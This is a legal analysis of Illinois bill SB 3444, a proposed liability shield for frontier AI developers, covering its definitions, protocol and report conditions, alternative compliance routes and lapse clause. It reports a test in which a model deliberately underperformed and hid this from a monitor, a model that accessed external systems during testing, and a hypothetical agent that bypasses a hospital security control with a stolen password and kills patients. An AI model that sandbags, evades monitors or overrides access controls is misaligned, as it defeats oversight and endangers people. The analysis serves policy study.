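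Developers can also derive one model from another through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. This can transfer some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Developers also distill their own large models into smaller versions for everyday use.

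A distilled model may be well below both thresholds. If one helps someone make a nerve agent, the victims would argue that the shield does not apply because no frontier model was involved. The developer would reply that the distilled model got its dangerous knowledge from the developer's large model, which therefore "materially enabled" the attack. This argument could defeat a negligence claim.

### Who is a "developer"?

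Under SB 3444, anyone who has trained a frontier model, or "initiated the training of" one, is a developer, whether an individual or an organization. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that California's SB 53 uses nearly the same words but adds requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates. Illinois's later law, SB 315, also has a $500 million revenue test. SB 3444 has none, so a university or a start-up without customers could qualify. Adding a revenue test to SB 3444 would have denied small companies its protection, rather than sparing them work as California's does.

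The words "initiated the training of" make sense in a law that imposes duties, because a regulator may want a company to take precautions before its model is finished. Their effect in a liability shield is less clear. A company might plan a run of 2 × 10^26 operations but abandon it a quarter of the way through, after spending $40 million and without producing a frontier model. Even if starting the run makes the company a developer, the shield would not cover harm from the unfinished model, because a critical harm has to involve an actual frontier model.

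The definition does not mention companies that only deploy another firm's model, such as a hospital that uses one to schedule surgery or a software company that builds an agent on top of one. Because they did not train the model, they get no shield, and ordinary law would still apply to claims against them. It is less clear whether the shield covers a company that sells a model trained by its parent or subsidiary, because SB 3444 does not mention affiliates.

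The two groups can also overlap. A cloud provider might train one frontier model and rent out a competitor's. That provider is a developer, and the definition of critical harm refers to "a frontier model", not to one the defendant trained, so it could claim protection for harm from the competitor's model. But the safety protocol must cover the developer's own frontier models, which suggests the drafters had only those in mind.

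### A "component of a system"

Both definitions depend on the bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence model". This is "an engineered or machine-based component of a system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Elena Gurevich, an AI and intellectual property attorney quoted by PPC Land, objects that this wording could cover parts of an AI system that are not themselves AI. She also argues that calling AI a component leaves nobody clearly responsible for it.

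The thresholds largely resolve her first objection, since an ordinary sensor or spam filter does not take 10^26 operations to train. Her second objection is more about the shield than this definition. The bill identifies the developer as the responsible party and then limits the developer's liability, and calling the model a "system" would not change that.

The word "component" matters more when the rest of the system is at fault. An AI agent is a model together with software that gives it instructions, tools and access to other computers. Suppose a developer's access controls fail and its agent shuts down a hospital network. Victims might blame the controls, which are not part of the model, to avoid the shield. That would work only if the model's role in the harm was immaterial. If the model generated the command to shut down the network, it probably caused or materially enabled the harm,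 whatever defect the victims allege.

The same word could help victims when a system contains several models. Three models that each took 4 × 10^25 operations exceed 10^26 in total, but each is a separate component, so none reaches the operations threshold. Unless one of them meets the cost threshold, the developer has no shield for harm they cause together.

SB 3444 also covers specialized models, so a model built only to design proteins could qualify if it were large enough. California limits its definition to foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The difference has had little practical effect so far. When Epoch searched in 2025 for biology, audio and game-playing models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, it found none.

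## What must a developer do to gain protection?

A company that has trained a frontier model does not get the liability shield automatically. Section 10(a) of the bill sets three conditions:

1. The developer did not cause the critical harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It published a safety and security protocol on its website and "adhered to" that protocol before releasing the model.
3. It published a transparency report on its website when it released the model.

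The first condition concerns the developer's fault, which a court would judge after a disaster. The developer can meet the other two conditions before anyone knows whether the model will cause harm.

Section 10(a) separates the second and third conditions with only a semicolon, without "and" or "or". A developer that published just one of the documents might argue that one is enough, but it would probably lose, because the Illinois General Assembly's synopsis of the bill joins the two with "and", and the next sentence of Section 10(a) treats them as a pair. The General Assembly's record lists no amendments, so nobody corrected the wording.

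### The safety and security protocol

Section 15 requires the protocol to include a "high-level summary" of seven topics, but the bill doesn't say how much detail a summary needs. The table compares the least a developer might write on each topic with what a thorough protocol would contain. The quoted entries are invented.

| Topic | Minimal entry | Thorough entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing for foreseeable critical harms | "We test our models for dangerous abilities before release." | What each test measures, who runs it, and how hard the testers try to draw out hidden abilities |
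| 2. Risk thresholds, how the developer decides whether a model has reached one, and what it may do then | "Senior staff decide whether a risk is severe. They may add safeguards or delay release." | Several levels for each type of risk, the test scores that point to each level, and the safeguards each level calls for |
| 3. Safeguards, and how the developer checks that they work | "We train our models to refuse dangerous requests, and we test whether they do." | Each safeguard, the attacks testers tried against it, and the failure rate the company will accept |
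| 4. "Whether and how" the developer uses third parties | "We do not use third parties." | Who the outside testers are, what access they get and for how long, and whether they may publish their findings |
| 5. Cybersecurity, including protection of unreleased model weights | "We follow industry-standard security practices." | Who can reach the weights, which attackers the defenses should withstand, and how the company would detect a theft |
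| 6. Monitoring and response, to the extent that the developer deploys the model itself | "We monitor for misuse and close accounts." | What the monitoring covers, how quickly staff review alerts, and when the company calls the police or withdraws the model |
| 7. How the developer decides that new risks call for more assessment | "We reassess models when we consider it necessary." | Specific triggers, such as new tools or a serious incident, with a deadline for the new assessment |

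A court might reject the barest of these entries, since "we test our models" hardly summarizes a procedure. The minimal entry on third parties would almost certainly pass, because a developer that uses no outside testers can satisfy "whether and how" by saying so. A company that only releases its model's weights for other people to run may not need an entry on the sixth topic.

Leading developers already publish much more than the minimum. Six days after SB 3444 went back to the Assignments Committee, OpenAI (2026) announced its 20-page *Frontier Governance Framework*, which could serve as a protocol. The company wrote it to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework touches on all seven topics in Section 15, in varying detail.

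The framework is most specific about thresholds. It sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control over a model. A model in the lowest CBRN tier offers little more than a search engine, or gives experts minor help. A model in the middle tier gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. A model in the top tier could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

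For security, OpenAI lists encrypted weights, access that requires approval from several people, and background checks on staff. It also describes how it detects and investigates incidents, and names events that could prompt a new assessment, such as further training that materially changes what a model can do.

Other parts are closer to the minimum. On third parties, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". Section 15 calls for "an illustrative summary of the potential actions" for each risk threshold, but OpenAI gives only a general rule that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until it has added enough safeguards. A victim's lawyer could argue that the missing summary alone makes the framework inadequate under Section 15.

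OpenAI's outside testing goes further than its written commitment. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, running without its separate biological filters, that rarely refused to help with evading biosecurity screening. Comparable versions of earlier models had refused more often. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so only one layer of protection had failed. A developer that had written "we do not use third parties" might have missed the problem and still met the condition.

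### The transparency report

Section 20 requires less than Section 15. The report must identify the model, summarize the results of the developer's assessments under its protocol, and describe what the developer did about any risks it found. A minimal report could be three sentences long: "This report concerns Model X. We assessed it under our protocol and it reached none of our thresholds. We therefore took no further steps."

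Developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic's card for two of its 2026 models is 319 pages long, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the day the model was released in September, is a good example of a thorough report. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", its highest level, for cybersecurity because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It rated Astra "High" for biology and chemistry, and below "High" for the ability to improve AI.

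The card gives the evidence behind these ratings. One biology test had 322 questions about virology lab problems, each requiring Astra to pick out every true statement and no false ones. Astra scored 55.78%, above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, which is about what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. It passed the threshold on three of four such tests when OpenAI counted refusals as correct to avoid underestimating it. OpenAI therefore treated the model as "High" as a precaution. The card also describes OpenAI's response, which included encrypting stored versions of the model, isolating the company's internal systems more strictly, and monitoring the model whenever it uses tools.

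Some of the results are unfavorable. Testers told Astra to do badly on purpose on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor reading its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, but nearly all of those from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behavior reliably. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tested Astra, had too little time for a deep analysis and could not complete some of its tests.

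Readers would want this information when deciding how far to trust the ratings. But Section 20 doesn't require developers to disclose the limits of their tests or outside testers' reservations, and developers could leave both out of a short "summary of the results".

The bill also has no rule about corrections. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in September, once to fix health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. Section 20 requires a summary of results, but it is unclear whether a report with a serious error on release day would meet that condition if the developer corrected it three weeks later.

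### How demanding are the conditions?

The developer chooses its own risk thresholds, and reaching one doesn't prevent it from releasing the model. Section 15 refers to thresholds for a "critical risk", a term the bill never defines. OpenAI's governance framework defines its top cyberattack tier in nearly the same words as the "Critical" rating in the Astra card, so OpenAI released a model that had reached the top of its own scale. It says it strengthened its protections considerably first, which may well have been enough. Under SB 3444, though, the company would only have to summarize its threshold and describe the steps it took, and nobody would have to agree before the release that those steps were adequate.

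The requirement to adhere to the protocol looks stricter because it covers what the company does as well as what it publishes, but how strict it is depends on what the company promised.

Suppose a developer promises every outside tester three weeks with each new model, then releases a model after giving one tester 18 days, the time SecureBio had between receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. The developer has broken its protocol and loses the shield. A developer that promises only that it "may" consult outside experts can consult none and still claim the shield, because it has kept to its protocol.

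The bill therefore gives developers seeking protection a reason to write vague protocols, because weak commitments would be safer for them to make. Vagueness was already a complaint about voluntary policies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, objects that the policy's sections on safeguards do not state a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

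A developer could also rewrite its protocol. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI was tightening its controls and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Another company whose model was about to cross a threshold could instead raise the threshold, publish the new protocol and adhere to that. SB 3444 sets no minimum time between publishing a protocol and releasing a model.

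The same incident exposes a problem with the word "release". A model that escapes during testing could cause a critical harm before the developer has released it, and so before any transparency report is due. The victims would argue that the developer has no shield, since Section 10(a) protects only a developer that "published" a report. The developer would answer that it hadn't missed any deadline. The victims have the better reading of the text, but a court might hesitate to punish a company for not publishing a report that wasn't yet due.

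A developer can keep the shield even if it stops following its protocol after releasing the model. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor a model it deploys, but Section 10(a) requires adherence only "prior to the release". A developer could therefore describe an excellent monitoring system and turn it off the day after release.

A company might be tempted to switch off its monitoring system because monitoring is expensive. OpenAI says that monitoring Astra's use of tools has a "significant compute cost". If the company knew that switching off the system was dangerous, its victims might defeat the shield by proving recklessness, but that is much harder than proving that the company broke a written promise.

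A developer may also redact both documents "as necessary" to protect model security and integrity, trade secrets and proprietary information. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed account of a safeguard could help somebody defeat it. But the developer doesn't have to mark what it removed, explain why, or give the state a complete copy. It could treat its test scores as proprietary and publish little more than its conclusions.

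No agency checks either document. Munis reports that the bill has no enforcement measure and quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, who calls publication "a very weak requirement" for "near total protection from liability". Weil is right about how little the documents must contain. The one check would come if victims sued, because a court would then have to decide whether the developer had met the conditions.

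The victims' lawyers would then have a strong incentive to search for defects, including ones unrelated to the harm. For example, if a protocol omitted the seventh topic, the developer could lose its shield against claims over a chemical attack that no reassessment would have prevented. The bill gives developers no chance to fix such mistakes afterward, so a sensible company would cover every topic, whatever it thought of the bill.

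But the court would check the documents against Sections 15 and 20, which list what a developer must describe but do not set a safety standard for its model. A protocol could satisfy Section 15 even if its threshold were reckless. To challenge the threshold, the victims would have to rely on the first condition and show that the developer had caused the harm recklessly.

### The exception for similar models

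Section 10(a) waives both publication conditions, the protocol and the report, if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks of critical harm between the new model and a frontier model it has already evaluated. That earlier evaluation must have been "substantially similar to this Act". The developer of a qualifying model only has to avoid causing critical harm intentionally or recklessly.

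The exception has a reasonable purpose. Companies update their models often, and readers would learn little from a new report on every minor fix. But a developer often has to test a model to find out whether the difference is minor.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November 2026, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI rated the two models at the same levels for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, and that they scored similarly on most of its tests of whether they behave as intended. But GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. During development, OpenAI saw the model become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and made adjustments.

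These differences would probably rule out the exception, since the bill refers to "any" material difference. But OpenAI found them by testing. A developer that skipped the tests because it expected a routine update might say it had foreseen no difference. Its victims would reply that a reasonable developer tests a model before assuming it is like the last one. The word "reasonably" supports them, but the bill doesn't say the developer must test first.

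A developer could also use the exception repeatedly while small changes accumulate. Suppose it evaluates ten successive models internally and publishes documents only for the first. If each model is much like the one before, the developer could claim the exception nine times, although the tenth model may be far more dangerous than the first. The victims could argue that an evaluation "substantially similar to this Act" has to include publication, which is a fair argument because the Act covers publishing at length and contains very little about how to evaluate a model. The developer would reply that the word used in the text is "evaluated", not "published".

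Read literally, the exception might not cover a model that is clearly safer than its predecessor, because a large reduction in risk is also a material difference. A court would probably avoid that result because it would require more paperwork for a safer model than for one as dangerous as its predecessor.

Developers have continued to publish reports on models that might have qualified. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the company's approach to safety for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for earlier models in the series. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and includes sections on jailbreaks and on deceiving users. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Under SB 3444, Anthropic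 might have kept its protection without publishing anything about Opus 5.

### Publication is optional

SB 3444 does not require developers to publish a safety plan, although Munis writes that it "requires companies to have a public AI safety plan". A developer could release its model without publishing either document and break no rule in the bill. The only consequence under the bill would be that the developer could not use the shield if the model later caused a critical harm.

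Under Section 15, a developer "shall create" a protocol "[i]n order to satisfy the requirements" of Section 10(a), and those requirements are only conditions for getting the shield. Section 20 introduces the transparency report in the same way.

The only conduct the bill calls a "violation" is making a false or misleading statement, or leaving out a material fact, in a certification to the Attorney General. Developers file that certification only if they seek the shield through an agreement with a federal agency. The bill sets no penalty for this violation.

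Other Illinois bills imposed real duties on developers. HB 3506 would have required them to publish a protocol, undergo a yearly audit, and publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days. *SB3261* (2026) would have required them to write, follow, and publish a safety plan, and *SB3312* (2026) included civil penalties for developers that failed to comply. SB 315, which Illinois eventually enacted, adds annual third-party audits, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

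SB 3444 lets each developer decide whether to seek protection, and the work needed to qualify would vary. OpenAI already publishes a framework and system cards, so it would need to do little more than check them against the bill's list of topics. A start-up with no such documents would have to prepare them, and might decide that a catastrophe was too unlikely to justify the effort. The public would then learn nothing about its safety practices through SB 3444, though its victims would keep their negligence claims.

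## Which other rules could a developer follow instead, and when would the Act lapse?

A developer could also get the liability shield without publishing anything under Sections 15 and 20. SB 3444 treats a developer as having met its conditions ("deemed compliance") if the developer agrees to follow certain European rules, makes a testing agreement with a federal agency, or complies with a similar law in another state.

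Developers do not have to use the European or federal option, though some reports describe it as mandatory. The Illinois General Assembly's synopsis joins the two with "or", and a developer that publishes its own protocol and transparency report under Section 10(a) needs neither.

Under Section 10(b), a developer using the European or federal option must also have already "produced" a safety and security protocol "in a manner substantially similar to this Act". Section 10(a), by contrast, requires a developer to have "published" its protocol and "adhered to" it. A developer using either Section 10(b) option could argue that an unpublished protocol is enough. Victims would reply that an unpublished protocol isn't "substantially similar" to one the Act expects on a website.

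| Option | What the developer must do | Must it also produce its own protocol? | What must it publish under SB 3444? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conditions, Section 10(a) | Publish a protocol, follow it until release, and publish a transparency report | Yes | Both documents |
| European rules, Section 10(b)(1) | Agree to be bound by them | Yes | Arguably nothing |
| Federal agreement, Section 10(b)(2) | Sign an agreement with three required terms and certify it to the Illinois Attorney General | Yes | Arguably nothing |
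| Another state's law, Section 25(b) | Comply with it | No | Nothing beyond what the other state requires |

### The European code of practice

The European option refers to "safety and security requirements" adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act. That article provides for codes of practice, which explain how AI companies can meet the AI Act's obligations. The only plausible source of these requirements is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) describes as an instrument under Article 56.

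The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. It sets out practices for managing "systemic risks", the AI Act's term for the dangers particular to those models.

Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while others have to show this another way. In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which would be enough for SB 3444. Of the five companies that Wired expected the bill to cover, only Meta was not on the list. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were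 not on it either.

The European option probably covers a voluntary code, because otherwise it would have nothing to refer to. A lawyer for the victims might still object that such a code contains no "requirements" and that nobody can be "bound" by it.

The AI Act itself is binding. The Commission's powers to demand information, access models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that signs the Code and then ignores it therefore risks enforcement in Europe.

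A developer that signs the Code and then breaks it might risk much less in Illinois, because SB 3444 requires only that the developer "agrees to be bound". Suppose a company signs the Code, skips the risk assessment for its next model, and the model causes a critical harm in Chicago. The Commission could investigate, but the company could still use the shield against the victims' negligence claims. If the company had relied on Section 10(a) instead, it would have lost the shield for skipping an assessment that it had promised in its own protocol to do before release.

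The bill also sets no date by which the developer must sign the Code, and companies can sign it "at any time", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Read literally, Section 10(b) would let a developer sign the day after a disaster. A court would probably not allow this, because the standard conditions apply at or before the model's release.

### An agreement with a federal agency

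The federal option requires an agreement that gives the agency access to the developer's frontier models for research and evaluation. The agreement must also facilitate evaluations, "such as an assessment of cyber and biological risks", and allow the government to release information about its evaluations of models that are already public.

The obvious agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

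Five companies have agreements with it. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, so OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies with announced agreements when Cunningham filed SB 3444 in February.

These agreements probably contain the first two terms. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release, and the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that evaluators can see what the models can do. The center focuses on risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to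 NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

It is less clear whether the agreements contain the third. NIST's announcement says they support "information-sharing", which might mean only sharing between the company and the government. A company whose agreement does not allow publication would have to renegotiate it or use another option.

The public might learn nothing even from an agreement with all three terms, because it only has to allow the government to release its findings. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had started asking why. The center had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. None of this would affect a developer's protection under SB 3444.

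A developer would still have its agreement if the center found that a model gives real help with making a nerve agent and the developer released the model without fixing the problem. Section 10(b) doesn't require the agency to have tested the model that caused the harm. A bad test result could, however, help victims prove that the developer was reckless.

The developer must file a certification with the Illinois Attorney General stating that its agreement has the required terms. The Attorney General decides how developers file but has no power to approve or reject the agreement. It is unclear what happens if a developer doesn't file. Section 10(b) treats the developer as compliant once it "enters into" the agreement, and the duty to certify is in Section 10(c). The developer would argue that it keeps the shield even if it certifies late.

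### Another state's law

Under Section 25(b), a developer counts as complying with SB 3444 if it complies with another state's "substantially similar frontier model safety and security framework". The developer doesn't need a separate protocol or a certificate. This option is stricter about conduct than the European one, because the developer must actually comply with the other state's law.

California's SB 53 is the law a developer could most likely follow instead, since it already makes large developers publish a safety framework and transparency reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California and New York laws "substantially harmonized" with Illinois's SB 315. A court applying Section 25(b) would compare California's law with SB 3444, not SB 315, but would probably find them similar enough.

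A large developer that already complied with California law would therefore probably have gained immunity in Illinois without doing anything more. Section 25(b) compares the safety frameworks, not the consequences of following them. This weakens an argument victims might make, that the two laws are too different because California's SB 53 imposes duties and SB 3444 grants immunity.

A start-up could claim the shield in Illinois by complying with California's lighter rules for developers with revenue below $500 million, even if it had never written the full protocol that Section 15 describes.

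California's SB 53 has no dollar threshold, so it would not apply to a developer whose only large model cost $120 million but took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That developer would comply with SB 53 only because the law places no duties on it, and a court should require more than that before taking away a victim's claim.

Proving compliance could be difficult too. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the frontier AI law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. An Illinois judge might have to decide whether a developer had complied with a California law that no California court had applied to it. The developer would point out that California had taken no action against it, and the victims would reply that the attorney general may not have investigated.

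Even if the victims won that argument, the developer might qualify for the shield in another way. OpenAI, for example, has signed the European Code, holds a federal agreement, is subject to California law and publishes its own documents. Its victims would have to show that it did not qualify on any of these four grounds, or prove that it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

### Would deemed compliance excuse recklessness?

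Section 10(b) might shield a developer from liability even if there is proof that it acted recklessly. The section treats the developer as having "complied with subsection (a)", which includes both the ban on causing the harm intentionally or recklessly and the publication conditions.

Suppose a developer has written a suitable protocol and signed the European Code. Its testers warn that a new model will guide a novice through making a nerve agent, but its managers release the model anyway and 200 people die. If the developer is deemed to have complied with everything in subsection (a), it keeps the shield despite its recklessness.

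The wording somewhat supports this broad reading. The exception for similar models, just before Section 10(b), waives "the requirements of paragraphs (1) and (2)", which are the two publication conditions. The drafters could have used the same phrase in Section 10(b), but they referred to the whole subsection.

On the narrow reading, Section 10(b) replaces only the publication conditions, so the victims could still sue for recklessness. A company can satisfy a publication rule by following an alternative set of rules, but whether it caused a disaster recklessly depends on what it knew and did, not on whether it signed an EU code. Sections 15 and 20 also support this reading because they use the word "requirements" for the publication conditions.

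The synopsis doesn't settle the question, because it refers to a developer that has "complied with these requirements" right after a sentence that covers both fault and publication.

The narrow reading is better because the broad one produces a bizarre result. A developer that published a detailed protocol and followed it would be liable for recklessness, while one that signed the European Code and ignored it would not be liable even for causing a disaster deliberately. Courts also tend to read a statute narrowly when it takes away common-law claims. But a developer would have good reason to argue for the broad reading with billions of dollars at stake. The legislature could have prevented the dispute by replacing "subsection (a)" with "paragraphs (1) and (2) of subsection (a)".

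Section 25(b) has the same problem, but worse, because it treats the developer as complying with "this Act". The same argument applies against the broad reading, since a company that follows California's disclosure rules has not shown that it behaved responsibly in every other respect.

### When the Act would lapse

Section 25(a) provides that the whole Act, including the liability shield, "shall no longer apply" once a federal statute or regulation imposes "overlapping requirements" on frontier developers.

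In a law that imposes duties, a lapse clause like this one saves companies from having to follow both state and federal rules. SB 3444 imposes hardly any duties, so if it lapsed, developers would mainly lose their immunity. Victims could again sue them for negligence unless the federal law itself limited liability.

Section 25(a) would end the Act even if Congress expressly allowed states to keep their own AI laws, so it differs from federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

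Even a narrow federal rule seems to be enough to count as "overlapping." Suppose a federal agency adopts a regulation that only requires frontier developers to report thefts of model weights. The regulation would cover a small part of what a protocol must contain, but it would overlap with the cybersecurity topic in Section 15, so it would arguably end the Act. Victims would have a reason to argue that even a minor federal rule overlaps with SB 3444, and developers would have to argue that it doesn't, although they usually complain about duplicate regulation.

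No official decides when the Act has lapsed, so a developer might publish its documents for two years, face a lawsuit, and learn from the judge that a federal regulation had removed its protection before the harm occurred.

SB 315 has a clearer process. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a state agency consults the Attorney General and lists federal rules that are substantially equivalent to the Illinois requirements or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will rely on a listed rule to satisfy the matching Illinois requirement, and SB 315 itself stays in force.

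SB 3444 also has no rule for harm that occurs before the lapse. If a disaster happens in March, Congress passes a law in June and the victims sue in September, the developer would argue that it had the shield when the harm occurred. The victims would argue that an Act that "shall no longer apply" can't block a lawsuit filed three months later. Illinois courts generally apply changes in substantive rights only to later events, which favors the developer. But the Act provides for its own end, and a court might read "no longer apply" more literally.

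### The federal position in December 2026

If SB 3444 had become law, it would probably still have been in force in December 2026. Federal policy on the safety of frontier models consists mainly of executive orders, voluntary commitments and bills that Congress hasn't passed.

Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and called for a proposal for federal legislation. Neither a proposal nor a successful challenge to a state's law would set requirements for developers. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. If the commission adopted such a standard as a regulation, that could end the Act. The order did not change who pays when an AI model causes harm.

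In June 2026, Trump signed an order on testing frontier models. The order creates a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If a participating developer's model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases it even to selected partners.

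The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalized the resulting framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The known parts concern testing and access to models, not compensation for victims.

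The framework is voluntary, so it sets no "requirements" in the ordinary sense, and an executive order is neither a law enacted by Congress nor a regulation. It is less clear whether a company taking part could use the federal option in Section 10(b). The company would give an agency access to its models for evaluation, but the process is secret, so the government probably could not release its findings.

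A third arrangement, the Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities, followed in late September. The heads of the largest AI companies promised to keep strong internal controls and work with outside auditors. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". TechSpot found no penalty for breaking it, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the results private. The agreement would not have ended the Act either.

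The Great American AI Act is the most likely of these measures to trigger Section 25(a). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the bill in June. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, it would require transparency and regular outside audits, and would block state laws on the "development" of AI models for three years. Auditors would judge both whether a company had followed its own plan and whether its precautions were adequate.

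On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from that draft, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. The bill's requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These overlap with SB 3444's conditions, so if the FRONTIER Act had passed, it would have ended the Illinois Act.

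None of the listed requirements concerns liability. If Congress passed the bill on those terms, developers would have new federal duties and Illinois victims would get their negligence claims back. But if the bill included a clause blocking state laws on AI "development", like the one in the June draft, developers might argue that the clause also blocked negligence claims over how they had trained a model.

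Congress has made little progress on such bills. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of them, which may be the FRONTIER Act, would impose transparency, incident-reporting and audit requirements on developers. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

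Blum (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, that Congress had approved a major law to speed up power and infrastructure projects, including those that supply data centers. Rules about building power plants don't overlap with rules about assessing AI models.

It is less clear whether the AI LEAD Act, the Senate proposal to let victims sue AI companies, would end the Illinois shield. The proposal deals directly with liability, but a right to sue doesn't look much like a "requirement" to publish or test anything. However, the US Supreme Court treated state tort duties as "requirements" in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 case about medical devices. If an Illinois court took the same view of federal liability rules, enacting the AI LEAD Act would end the shield.

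## What would the shield do to a lawsuit?

A hypothetical case shows what SB 3444 would take away from victims and what it would leave them. A billing company uses an AI agent to collect records from Chicago hospitals. One night, while unsupervised, the agent uses a stolen password to get past a security control at one hospital and disables the hospital's whole network. Patient monitors and medication records stop working, and 120 patients die.

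The agent runs on a frontier model whose developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer's staff normally test how a new model behaves when a security control blocks it, but they carelessly skipped the test for this model.

In this example, a human who did the same would have committed a qualifying crime, so the deaths are a critical harm. The developer also never promised this particular test in its protocol, since it could lose the shield by breaking such a promise.

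No court has applied SB 3444, so any account of its effects is an inference from its text and from rulings on other Illinois laws.

### From complaint to judgment

Without the bill, the families would sue the developer for negligence, strict product liability and recklessness, and would need to win on only one. The skipped test gives them a good negligence claim, although the developer would argue that it owed no duty to patients who had never used its model. If a jury awarded $5 million for each death, the developer would owe $600 million.

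Under SB 3444, the developer would ask the judge to dismiss the negligence and strict liability claims before trial. The families could argue that the documents did not meet the requirements of Sections 15 and 20, or that a human had meaningfully intervened. If those arguments failed, proof that the developer had carelessly skipped the test would no longer be enough to hold it liable.

| Claim against the developer | What the families must prove | 120 deaths, no bill | 120 deaths, SB 3444 | 90 deaths, SB 3444 |
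|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | The model was a defective product, and the defect caused the deaths | Available | Barred | Available |
| Negligence | A careful developer would have run the test, and running it would have prevented the deaths | Available | Barred | Available |
| Recklessness | The developer knew of a serious danger and disregarded it | Available | Available | Available |
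| Intent | The developer meant to cause the deaths, or knew they were almost certain | Available | Available | Available |

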